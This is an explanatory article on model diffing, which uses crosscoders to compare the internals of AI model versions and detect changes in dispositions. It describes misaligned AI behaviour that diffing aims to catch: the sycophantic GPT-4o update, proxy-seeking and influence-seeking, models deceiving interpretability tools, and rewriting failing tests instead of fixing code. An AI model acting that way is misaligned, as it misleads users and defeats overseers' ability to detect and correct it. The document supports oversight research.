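# Model diffing with crosscoders to track changes in dispositions across model versions

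## What model diffing compares and what it is meant to catch

Model diffing compares the internal activity of two or more versions of an AI model to find what changed between them. The name comes from software engineering, where a "diff" tool shows only the lines that differ between two versions of a program. Developers often retrain and adjust their models, and a change they make for one purpose can alter how a model behaves elsewhere. Ordinary tests catch such a side effect only if somebody thought to test for it. Researchers hope that diffing will reveal these changes without anyone having to guess them beforehand.

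One of the main tools for model diffing is the crosscoder, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. It is used to compare the internals of language models.

### Activations, features and dictionaries

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, typically a few thousand long, and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at a given layer for a given piece of text.

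Most numbers in the list do not stand for a single thing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, explains that a single neuron (one of the model's individual computing units) often responds strongly to several concepts with no evident connection. The usual explanation is superposition, in which concepts share numbers because the model has more concepts to keep track of than numbers to store them in. Each concept has a direction in activation space, where every possible activation is a point, and the directions overlap a little. The overlap does limited harm because only a few of the concepts matter for any one token.

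A direction of this kind is called a feature. Ideally, a feature stands for one concept, such as French text or an apology. Barez and colleagues also require that the feature's strength predict the presence of the concept, and that turning the feature up or down change the model's behaviour accordingly. Researchers have found a single direction that moves a model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues warn that other structures in the model may also contribute to refusal. So even if a known feature looks the same in two versions, the concept behind it may still have changed.

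Nobody knows the directions in advance, so researchers train a second, much smaller network to find them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes in an activation and tries to rebuild it from a large dictionary of features. Each feature has a decoder vector, which is its direction, and for every activation the SAE works out how strongly each feature is present. The rebuilt activation is a weighted sum:

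activation ≈ constant + strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

"Sparse" means that training forces nearly all of the strengths to zero, so a handful of features must account for each activation. This pressure favours directions that recur across many texts. A researcher then labels a feature after reading the passages on which it is strongest. The label is a guess until somebody checks it by steering, which means adding or subtracting the feature's direction while the model runs and watching whether the behaviour changes. Plenty of features fail this check, and Barez and colleagues warn that many may be illusory or play no causal role.

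A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on two models together. It encodes both models' activations on the same text as a single set of feature strengths, then reconstructs each model's activations using a separate decoder vector per feature for each model. Both of a feature's vectors are fairly long when both models use it, but if only one does, the vector for the other model shrinks towards zero because it has nothing to reconstruct. Researchers can therefore sort the features by comparing these lengths. Features that belong to only one model are the first candidates for what changed, though some turn out to be artifacts of the crosscoder's training. The dictionaries are large. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) used one with 131,072 features, of which about 200 were active at a time.

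### What counts as a version

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large amount of text. The resulting base model can continue a document but does not reliably act as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it further on prompts paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a reward signal scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scores may come from human ratings, a second model that imitates such ratings, or automatic checks such as whether a program passes its tests. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard pipeline of pretraining, SFT and "preference alignment", which covers both reinforcement learning from human feedback and simpler methods that train directly on pairs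 of preferred and rejected responses. The stages after pretraining are together called post-training, and fine-tuning loosely means any further training of an existing model.

A version can be a checkpoint (a copy saved during training), a fine-tune that a business has made for customer service or medical triage, or a new release. New releases are the hardest case because they often differ from the old model in their whole design, including the number of layers and the length of the activations. Checkpoints and fine-tunes are easier, partly because their layers match. Researchers have also found that an SAE trained on a base model largely still works on its fine-tuned descendants, which suggests that fine-tuning leaves most of the structure alone. If so, the list of real changes should be short compared with the full dictionary.

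Users cannot always tell that they have a new version. OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, all under one name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, gives a starker example. It compared its October results for ChatGPT-5, obtained through OpenAI's API, with another benchmark's results from August and found that the balance of good and bad conduct had reversed. Results for GPT-4o stayed about the same between the two tests, so a difference in procedure is unlikely to explain the reversal. Outsiders can notice a shift like this but cannot diff the versions, because diffing requires the model's activations, which developers of closed models do not release.

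### Where the idea came from

People compared neural networks long before anyone spoke of diffing them. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) review this history in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Much of it consists of methods for measuring how similar two networks' representations are overall. An auditor can learn from such a score that something changed, but not what. Lindsey and colleagues credit OpenAI's Clarity team, an interpretability group led by Chris Olah, with the idea of using a diff for safety, so that a reviewer could concentrate on how a model differs from one already in use. The team formulated the problem in 2018, and Olah presented it as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019.

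The idea reached a wider audience in November 2019 through *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a forum post that the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger presented as his interpretation of Olah's beliefs. Hubinger (2019) described diffing as a way for an overseer to follow how a model changes during training, in terms of concepts the overseer can inspect. He also made a more general case for looking inside models before releasing them. If developers find that a model has learned a "potentially dangerous proxy", they can discard the model and start again. Hubinger added that this works as long as the model isn't actively trying to deceive the tools.

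Model diffing had no good method for five years, until the crosscoder note of October 2024. Crosscoders were first meant to follow features across the layers of a single model, but the same method also works across models. The note describes a trial on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, and presents the results as preliminary, like those in a lab meeting talk.

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares model diffing to reviewing a software update, where a programmer uses a tool to find the 50 lines that changed instead of auditing a million. Tests written by people cover only the risks that people have thought of, whereas a diff might reveal "unknown unknowns". But a crosscoder is less reliable than a code diff, which shows exactly which lines changed. The crosscoder's dictionary only approximates the models' activations, so a change in the part it fails to reconstruct won't appear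 in the diff. Anthropic also acknowledges that a single diff can yield thousands of features, of which only a small fraction may matter for safety.

### Dispositions, and why they are hard to read off

Changes in disposition matter most for safety. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses "disposition" to mean a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests, accepting correction or shutdown, and passing up chances to expand its own access. A disposition holds across many situations, including ones that nobody has tried yet.

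The ability to write a convincing lie is a capability, which is different from a disposition to lie. A new version of a model can gain the capability without any change in the disposition.

A disposition is easier to confuse with a single behaviour. For example, sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong, but researchers usually measure it by counting how often a model drops a correct answer after the user suggests a wrong one. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that this count combines the strength of the suggestion's influence with how strongly the model favoured its original answer. They separated the two in 13 checkpoints from five model families and found what look like two tendencies with different origins. Every base model already deferred to claims in the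 prompt and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. The tendency to give way in conversation when a user merely objects to an answer was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained one. A diff between a base model and its chat version might reasonably show the second tendency as new, but it should not show the first as new.

A disposition is also different from a feature. A model needs some representation of flattery to summarise a novel about a courtier, and that feature may be strongly active even when the model isn't flattering anyone. A disposition may also depend on many features at once, or on when the model uses them. Finding a feature labelled "flattery" in only one of two models therefore doesn't yet show how that model tends to act, but it is a reason to test the feature by steering.

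Kaplan's experiment shows that a model's disposition can change well before its visible behaviour does. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all, then measured both their answers to test questions and how far their activations had moved along directions associated with particular traits. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two measures rose together. In Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before answering, the activations moved steadily as the harmful share rose, but the answers stayed the same even at 75% and changed only at 90%. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same model's answers shifted in step with its activations. The models are small and Kaplan induced the change on purpose, so the result may not generalise. Still, it is direct evidence that a model's activations can reveal a change that doesn't appear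 in its answers.

### Proxies, influence and slow change

Safety researchers worry about two dispositions in particular, and the best-known description of both is in a forum post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019). The post starts from the fact that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure. It is much easier to train a system to persuade someone than to help that person work out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. The measure is a proxy that tracks the goal at first but diverges from it as optimisation gets more powerful. Proxy-seeking is the disposition to pursue a measured stand-in (a score, approval, passing tests) where it departs from the goal.

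The second is influence-seeking, which means acting to gain or keep resources, control or continued existence beyond what the task needs. Christiano argues that training selects whatever performs well, and that performing well is also a good strategy for a system that seeks influence. Such a system would therefore score highly, and training would not select against it. Christiano says it is unknown how often training would produce one. Training modifies models gradually, which is reassuring because a model might come to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from influence-seeking. But once a model is that sophisticated, a small increase in influence-seeking could improve its score just as much as a small improvement in its grasp of the intended goal.

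The post's proxy story ends in a "whimper", a slow loss of human control in which there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. The influence story ends in a "bang", a sudden breakdown after a long period in which the systems made themselves useful and looked harmless. Christiano was writing about whole societies over years, but the distinction between slow and sudden failure also applies to a series of model releases, which is much smaller in scale.

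A sudden change between two versions is large, so comparing them has a fair chance of catching it. Drift is a change in disposition that accumulates over versions in steps too small to notice individually. (Kaplan uses the word more broadly, for any change of disposition.) Suppose a developer's tests reliably detect only shifts of at least three percentage points in how often a model gives in to a mistaken user. Ten updates that each add one point will all pass, and the tenth model will give in ten points more often than the original. The developer can instead compare each new version with a fixed older one, but much else will have changed between them, and the auditor has to find the one change that matters among all the rest. If crosscoders succeed at detecting sudden changes, that is only weak evidence that they can detect drift, and the reverse is also true.

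### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Advocates of diffing often cite the update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI rolled out on April 24 and 25, 2025. Within two days, the new version was plainly flattering users and, worse, endorsing their doubts, feeding their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day. It first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

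OpenAI gave a fuller account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It reported that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes appear to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This is a mild and recognisable form of proxy-seeking, because a thumbs-up is used as a proxy for a good answer, but people sometimes give it to an agreeable answer instead.

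None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were favourable.

Jiralerspong and Bricken write that diffing "could have hypothetically flagged" the behaviour, and Anthropic calls this possible. This is conjecture, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a test of it. Only OpenAI has both versions of the model, and its list of remedies consists of better evaluations, more hands-on testing and stricter approval, with no mention of comparing the models' internals. The means to compare them do exist. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* recounts how Wang and colleagues used SAEs on GPT-4o in 2025 and found features for undesirable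 personality traits, though they were studying how training on narrowly harmful data makes a model misbehave in general. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) is closer in subject. It applies a single SAE to base and post-trained models, though not GPT-4o, to follow one sycophancy feature through both.

The simplest kind of diff, a search for features that exist only in the new version, may not have worked, because sycophancy tends to be present before the later stages of training. Yang and colleagues measured it at every training stage in three open model families, using three benchmarks. By the end of SFT, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score that they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Later stages can still have a large effect. In OLMo 3, one of the three families, agreement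 with users' opinions rose from 79.6% after SFT to 93.5% in the final model, mostly during a last round of reinforcement learning. These results also don't rule out human feedback as a cause in GPT-4o's case, where OpenAI itself pointed to user ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out a mechanism by which flaws in such feedback lead training to favour agreement over accuracy, though "amplifies" suggests that the tendency already exists. If the April update strengthened a tendency that GPT-4o already had, the relevant feature would probably have shown up as shared between the two versions, and an auditor would have had to notice that it had become active more strongly or more often.

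Even if a diff had clearly flagged the problem, somebody would have had to act on it. OpenAI's own testers had warned the company, but it gave more weight to good scores and happy users. It might well have also discounted a feature labelled "flattery" that was one among thousands in a diff.

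## Training a crosscoder on two versions of a model

To diff two versions of a model, an auditor must train a crosscoder on that pair, without changing either model. The auditor first chooses a layer and the text to run through both models. A change that doesn't affect that layer's activations on that text won't appear in the diff, however well the crosscoder is trained.

### Choosing the layer and the text

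A crosscoder used for diffing usually reads one layer near the middle of each model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) chose the middle in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* because they expected the richest representations there, and Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) give the same reason in *Delta-Crosscoder*. Both papers also cite earlier findings that fine-tuning mostly changes the upper layers, so using the middle layer is a convention that hasn't been shown to be the best choice.

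*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) shows that an auditor who follows the convention of using the middle layer can miss a change. The study compared Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model with 36 layers, with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools. It used a modified crosscoder that reserves some features for each model. At layer 13, amplifying a single feature reserved for the tuned model raised that model's rate of naming the right tool by 65 percentage points. The study found no reserved feature that responded to tool use at layer 18, the middle of the model, or at layer 24, though a crosscoder with other settings might have found one at layer 18. An auditor can also train one crosscoder on many layers at once, as Lindsey and colleagues did with ten layers from each of three models, but the compute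 grows in proportion to the number of layers.

A crosscoder can learn a feature only if the text it is trained on activates that feature. For example, a new version of a model might be more likely to rewrite a failing test instead of fixing the program. If the text contains no failing tests, the crosscoder can't learn a feature for this tendency.

Even after a dictionary is trained, the choice of text determines which features can be observed. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens of web text through an SAE with about 131,000 features. With 256-token passages, 15% of the features never became active. This fell to 5% with 1,024-token passages, the length used to train the SAE, and to 1% with 256-token passages from a collection closer to the training text.

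The training data is usually half web text and half chat transcripts, which generally come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found only about 20% fewer exclusive features when they trained on pretraining text alone. Either much of the difference between a base model and its chat version shows on ordinary text, or many exclusive features have little to do with chat.

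The replies in public transcripts were written by other chatbots, but a disposition shows most directly in what a model itself writes, so text from the compared models seems a better choice. Kassem and colleagues added some of this text by having the base model answer half of 200,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then running both models over all of the results. They also included the fine-tuning data where they had it, but leaving it out made no qualitative difference. This is encouraging for outside auditors, who rarely have that data.

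Chat formatting also complicates the comparison, because chat models mark the turns of a conversation with special control tokens that mean little to a base model. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane and colleagues, 2024) found that the official format often broke the base model, and used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels instead. Minder and colleagues kept the official format for the same pair of models and found that 40% of the features exclusive to the chat model were active mainly on the control tokens, so the plain labels probably hid some real differences.

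The settings below come from four runs on open models. The Pile and FineWeb are large public text collections, and FineWeb's text comes from the web.

| Study | Models compared | Features | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 16,384 | 400 million tokens: half the Pile, half LMSYS |
| Minder and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, base and chat (main experiment) | 73,728 | 200 million tokens, used twice: half FineWeb, half LMSYS |
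| Jiralerspong and Bricken | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B | 131,072 | 100 million pairs of activations: half FineWeb, half LMSYS |
| Kassem and colleagues | Models of 1 to 9 billion parameters and narrow fine-tunes of them | about 17,000 to 20,000 | about 200 million tokens: FineWeb, LMSYS, fine-tuning data and 20 million tokens of prompts with model-written replies |

### Recording and normalising the activations

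Both models process the same text, which gives the crosscoder a pair of activations for every token. Versions of one model normally use the same tokenizer, so their activations line up token by token. Models from different families often need an extra step to match tokens.

At two bytes per number, storing the activations of two models the size of Gemma 2 2B on 400 million tokens would take about 3.7 terabytes. Kissane and colleagues instead kept a buffer of activations in memory and shuffled it during training.

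Some activations are large enough to disrupt training. The first token of a passage usually causes the most trouble, so Kissane and colleagues dropped it. Jiralerspong and Bricken found activations in Qwen up to ten times the median length, and excluded from the loss any activation more than twice the median length in its batch.

The auditor then rescales the activations. Training minimises squared error, so if one model's activations are longer, errors in rebuilding them will dominate the total. Jiralerspong and Bricken scale both models' activations to a median length of √((d₁ + d₂)/2), where d₁ and d₂ are how many numbers each model's activation contains. For two versions of the same design, this is √d, or 64 for a model with 4,096 numbers per activation.

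Any remaining difference in scale affects the diff. If the new version's activation norms are 20% larger throughout, a feature that both versions use in the same way may get decoder norms of 1.0 and 1.2, and look slightly more important in the new version. Minder and colleagues saw this kind of shift in Gemma, whose chat version has larger activation norms than the base.

### The encoder, the decoders and the loss

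Call the base model A and the fine-tuned model B. For a token x in its context, aᴬ(x) and aᴮ(x) are the two models' activations. The dictionary has D features, numbered i = 1 to D. The encoder computes the strength of each feature from both activations together:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢᴬ · aᴬ(x) + eᵢᴮ · aᴮ(x) + bᵢ)

Here fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i. The encoder vectors eᵢᴬ and eᵢᴮ have as many entries as the activations. The dot is the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and it measures how far the activation points along the encoder vector. The offset bᵢ is a single number. ReLU replaces any negative result with zero.

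Each model then has its own decoder:

rᴬ(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢᴬ + cᴬ

rᴮ(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢᴮ + cᴮ

The reconstructions are rᴬ(x) and rᴮ(x), the decoder vectors of feature i are dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ, and cᴬ and cᴮ are constant lists. Σᵢ means a sum over all features.

Because both models share fᵢ(x), the crosscoder cannot cleanly represent a new version that applies an old concept in more situations than before. Minder and colleagues describe a significant limitation: they cannot distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an existing one that the model now uses in different situations. A growing tendency to flatter could well come from an existing concept being used differently.

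Training adjusts the encoder and decoders to make the following loss small, on average, over all the tokens:

L(x) = ‖aᴬ(x) − rᴬ(x)‖² + ‖aᴮ(x) − rᴮ(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

The double bars mean the length, or norm, of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is an L1 penalty, which keeps the features sparse, and λ sets its weight. The penalty has to include the decoder norms because training could otherwise lower it by halving every strength and doubling every decoder vector, which would leave the reconstructions unchanged.

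An ordinary SAE trained on the two activations joined end to end would have nearly the same formula. It would use the norm of the two decoder vectors joined together, √(‖dᵢᴬ‖² + ‖dᵢᴮ‖²), while the crosscoder uses the sum of their norms, ‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that the joint norm does not produce exclusive features.

Suppose a feature has a norm of 2.0 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the base. With separate norms, the penalty per unit of strength is proportional to 2.1, and shrinking the base vector to zero lowers this to 2.0. With the joint norm, the figure starts at √4.01, or about 2.0025, so the same step lowers it by only 0.0025. In general, as a vector gets shorter, the reduction in penalty from shortening it a little further stays constant under the separate sum but approaches zero under the joint norm. The joint norm therefore leaves a small, nearly useless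 base vector in place, while the separate sum removes it unless it reduces the base model's error enough to offset its penalty. However, the joint norm gives a better trade-off between error and the total number of active features, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest it where exclusive features are of no interest.

The limited size of the dictionary pushes the other way, toward shared features. A shared feature incurs the penalty twice but also reduces error in both models, so its net benefit is about double that of a comparable exclusive feature. When the dictionary can't hold every feature, training tends to keep the shared ones. The L1 penalty can also erase the base vector of a feature that the base model uses, so many newer crosscoders replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch.

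Training is sensitive to how the crosscoder is initialized. Minder and colleagues started the crosscoder with identical weights for both models, so that every feature began as shared and could become exclusive only through training. They found that the initial length of the decoder vectors was crucial for convergence, and that the value that worked ranged from 0.05 to 1.0 depending on the model and the sparsity rule. Another common problem is dead features, which stop activating. Jiralerspong and Bricken counted a feature as dead after 10 million tokens without activity, and added a term to the loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. They also began with 1,000 active features per token and reduced this to 200 over the first 5,000 steps.

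A low reconstruction error does not guarantee that a crosscoder's reconstructions preserve the model's behavior. Shportko and colleagues trained 48 crosscoders with different settings and fed the reconstructed activations back into the tool-using model. The correlation between the training error and the change in the model's tool use was only 0.08.

### Sorting the features by decoder norm

After training, the auditor compares the two decoder norms of each feature. Papers do this with different formulas. Jiralerspong and Bricken and Kassem and colleagues use a simple ratio, written here so that 1 means exclusive to the fine-tuned model B:

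simple ratio = ‖dᵢᴮ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

Minder and colleagues divide the difference between the norms by the larger of the two:

Minder measure = ½ × (1 + (‖dᵢᴮ‖ − ‖dᵢᴬ‖) / max(‖dᵢᴬ‖, ‖dᵢᴮ‖))

Both formulas run from 0 to 1 and give 0.5 when the norms are equal, so they are easy to confuse. Kassem and colleagues and Minder and colleagues each credit their own formula to Lindsey and colleagues, which adds to the confusion. Shportko and colleagues use the logarithm of the ratio of the two norms, which is zero when the norms are equal and has no upper limit.

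| Norm in base | Norm in fine-tuned | Simple ratio | Minder measure | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.952 | 0.975 | 3.00 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The cut-offs vary too. Minder and colleagues call a feature exclusive to the chat model if it scores 0.9 or above on their measure, so the base vector can be up to a fifth as long as the chat vector. The same cut-off on the simple ratio would limit it to a ninth. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use 0.95, which on the simple ratio means one vector is less than a nineteenth as long as the other. In tests on synthetic data, Jiralerspong and Bricken used 0.8, or less than a quarter as long.

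The feature in the middle row of the table falls outside the band of 0.4 to 0.6 that Minder and colleagues use for shared features. A band of 0.3 to 0.7, like the one in the Gemma replication, would include it if applied to the simple ratio. A count of exclusive features therefore means little unless it is reported with the formula and cut-off used.

### Results on Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemma 2 2B

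Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. When they plotted the relative norms, the features fell into three clear groups: shared, exclusive to the base model, and exclusive to the fine-tuned model. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive features, or about half a percent of the dictionary. This fits the expectation that fine-tuning leaves most of a model unchanged, and it means an auditor can examine fewer than ten thousand features instead of a million.

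Lindsey and colleagues say that most of the exclusive features were not immediately interpretable. Their examples, which they describe as cherry-picked, include base-model features for conversations between people and assistants that go against the way Claude is trained to behave.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later proposed an explanation. When the dictionary is too small, the crosscoder learns an exclusive feature only if it is active often, so the feature ends up covering several unrelated concepts. In their comparisons, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones. They could not fully explain why the two models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features. One possibility is that fine-tuning slightly altered a concept, and the crosscoder stored the old and new forms as separate features.

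In almost all of the shared features, the two decoder vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, which suggests that the concept works the same way in both models. In a few thousand, however, the directions were largely unrelated or even opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way, but did not investigate further. Sorting by norm misses such features because their two vectors have similar norms, so an auditor should also compute the cosine similarity of each pair (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated, −1 for opposite). This seems unlikely to reveal anything about dispositions, though, since Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that features of this kind tend to respond to single tokens in specific contexts.

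Kissane and colleagues reproduced the main pattern on Gemma 2 2B, with open weights and code. They trained with the L1 penalty and chose most settings from experience with SAEs, without tuning them systematically. The features again formed three groups, and most of the shared ones again had similar directions in both models, with a few clear exceptions. About 225 features were exclusive to the chat model and about 60 to the base model, whereas the two counts were nearly equal in Claude. They examined only a handful of these exclusive features. One chat feature was active at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant's reply. One base feature seemed to mark the point where an assistant starts to answer.

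On average, 81 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained about 78% of the variance in the activations. The replication also reports that 95% of the loss was "recovered", but this is measured against deleting the activations altogether, which is a lenient baseline. The dictionary still misses a good deal of what the models compute at this layer, since feeding the reconstructions back into the models raised their prediction loss by 0.45 to 0.49. That increase multiplies perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 1.6.

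Minder and colleagues recounted the exclusive features in this crosscoder and got 265 for the chat model and 98 for the base, presumably because they used different cutoffs. Their own L1 crosscoder, trained on the same models at the same layer, had 3,176 features marked as exclusive to the chat model, though its dictionary was only four and a half times as large. They suggest that the larger dictionary and the official chat format account for part of the gap, but many of the extra features were wrongly marked as exclusive. The number of exclusive features evidently depends on the crosscoder as well as on the models, so it is a poor measure of how much a model has changed.

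### Reading a feature

Auditors use a language model to label the features because there are so many. For each feature, it reads the passages where the feature is most active, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short label.

A feature's label depends on which passages are used to write it. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest examples are crisp but often fail to cover the feature's weaker activity, while labels based on examples from the whole range can be too vague to be useful. They used passages of 32 tokens and expected to do badly on features that stay active over longer stretches. A tendency that builds up over a long conversation would be hard to recognise from passages this short.

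Researchers test a label by giving it to a second language model, along with some passages that activate the feature and some that don't. The model tries to tell them apart, and the detection score is the share it gets right. Jiralerspong and Bricken used ten strongly activating passages and ten random ones, and called a feature interpretable if it scored at least 0.8, or 16 correct out of 20. A model guessing at random would reach that score about 0.6% of the time, or for nearly 800 features in a dictionary of 131,072. Minder and colleagues made the test harder by choosing inactive passages that resemble the active ones in meaning, so their scores are not comparable with Jiralerspong and Bricken's.

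A single score is also unreliable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch et al., 2026) compared four ways of scoring labels on SAEs for two models and found that detection was the steadiest overall. But when it rescored the same features on fresh passages, stable differences between features accounted for only 18% of the variation in detection scores in one model and 7% in the other. The ten best-scoring features on one set of passages overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict. Scores averaged over many features were much more stable. An auditor who relies on one feature's label should therefore score that label several times on different passages.

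Even a reliable detection score measures only how well a label predicts when a feature is active, not how well it describes what the feature does. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation. Its effect is easy to describe, but the texts that activate it are not, and its label scored only 0.6, so a threshold of 0.8 would discard it. Features behind a disposition may well be like this, so a low score is a weak reason to drop a feature that exists in only one version.

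Thousands of labels are too many to read carefully, so Jiralerspong and Bricken had the labelling model also flag anything potentially harmful, and they looked at the flagged features first. The prompt listed concerns such as deception, censorship and violence, and ended with a catch-all. It did not list sycophancy or the pursuit of influence. Flagging features this way brings back some of the guesswork that diffing is supposed to avoid, because a feature for an unforeseen problem could be labelled accurately and still go unread.

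Training a crosscoder on small models takes a modest amount of computing. Jiralerspong and Bricken needed about 24 hours on three H100 graphics processors to collect activations for a pair of models, and another 24 hours on one H100 to train each crosscoder. Labelling took roughly 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 per experiment, which may well have cost more than the processor time. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues put the cost of labelling a million features with a much cheaper open model at about $200. For Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues estimate 8 hours on an H100 to collect each model's activations, 10 hours on an older A100 to train a crosscoder, and 6 more on an H100 to find the passages that activate its features most strongly. An 8-billion-parameter model took them two and a half to three times as much computing.

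## Checking whether a feature marked as new is really new

A crosscoder marks a feature as exclusive to the new version when the feature's decoder vector for the old version is close to zero, but the old version may still have the concept. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found that this was true of about two thirds of the features that an L1 crosscoder had marked as exclusive. They traced the mistakes to the L1 penalty, developed a way to detect them, and showed that a different sparsity rule avoids most of them.

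### Two errors that the L1 penalty causes

The first error, Complete Shrinkage, can occur when a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. The penalty can then push the base decoder vector to zero.

The loss Lindsey and colleagues introduced can make a concept look new in the chat model when the base model already uses it weakly. The loss adds the squared error to λ times a feature's contribution to a model's activation, which is the feature's strength times its decoder norm. If no other feature covers the concept, the loss is lowest when the contribution is λ/2 below its true size, or zero if the true size is less than λ/2. With λ = 1, a true contribution of 1.0 in the chat model becomes 0.5, and one of 0.4 in the base model becomes zero. The crosscoder then shows no use of the concept in the base model, even though the base model uses it at 40% of the chat model's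 strength. The missing 0.4 ends up in the base model's reconstruction error.

The second error is Latent Decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two features, one for each model. The L1 penalty is no obstacle to this, because both arrangements cost the same. Take a concept with strength 1 that both models write with a vector of length 1:

| Arrangement | Decoder norms (base, chat) | L1 cost | Slots under BatchTopK |
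|---|---|---|---|
| One shared feature | (1, 1) | 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 | 1 |
| Two separate features | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1) = 2 | 2 |

The reconstructions are identical too, so nothing in the loss favours the honest arrangement.

L1 training favors splitting a concept when the two models use it on partly different texts. A faithful dictionary would then need three features: one for texts where both models use the concept, one for texts where only the chat model does, and one for texts where only the base model does. An L1 crosscoder reaches the same loss with two, which frees a place in the dictionary. But the feature it marks as exclusive to the chat model then also activates on texts where both models use the concept.

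Minder and colleagues found such splits in their L1 crosscoder. In 109 pairs of a "chat-only" and a "base-only" feature, the two decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were active mainly on different texts, and in some they almost never overlapped. Those last pairs reflect a real difference in when the models use a concept that both have.

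### How BatchTopK avoids most of this

A BatchTopK crosscoder doesn't penalize the size of feature activations. For a batch of n tokens, it ranks every feature activation by its strength times the sum of the feature's two decoder norms, keeps the top n × k, and sets the rest to zero. Minder and colleagues used k = 100 for Gemma. During training, the crosscoder also learns a fixed threshold, which replaces the ranking afterwards so that a feature's activity on one token doesn't depend on the rest of the batch.

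Without a penalty on vector length, a weak base vector can stay as long as it reduces the error at all, which removes the cause of Complete Shrinkage. Splitting a shared feature in two is now at a disadvantage, because the two features take up two of the limited slots and each ranks lower than the shared feature would, with a score of 1 instead of 2.

The ranking still favours shared features. A feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model ranks above an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. Minder and colleagues tried letting each model fill its own slots. More features were then marked as exclusive, but more of them were split concepts. The number of genuinely exclusive features did not rise. They concluded that the bias towards sharing is useful protection against this.

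### Latent Scaling

Decoder norms come out of the training process whose errors are in question, so a check has to go back to the activations. Latent Scaling asks how well a feature's chat vector explains the base model's activations if it may take whatever size fits best. With A for the base model and B for the chat model, the best size for feature i in the base model is

βᵢᴬ = the value of β that minimises Σₓ ‖β fᵢ(x) dᵢᴮ − aᴬ(x)‖²

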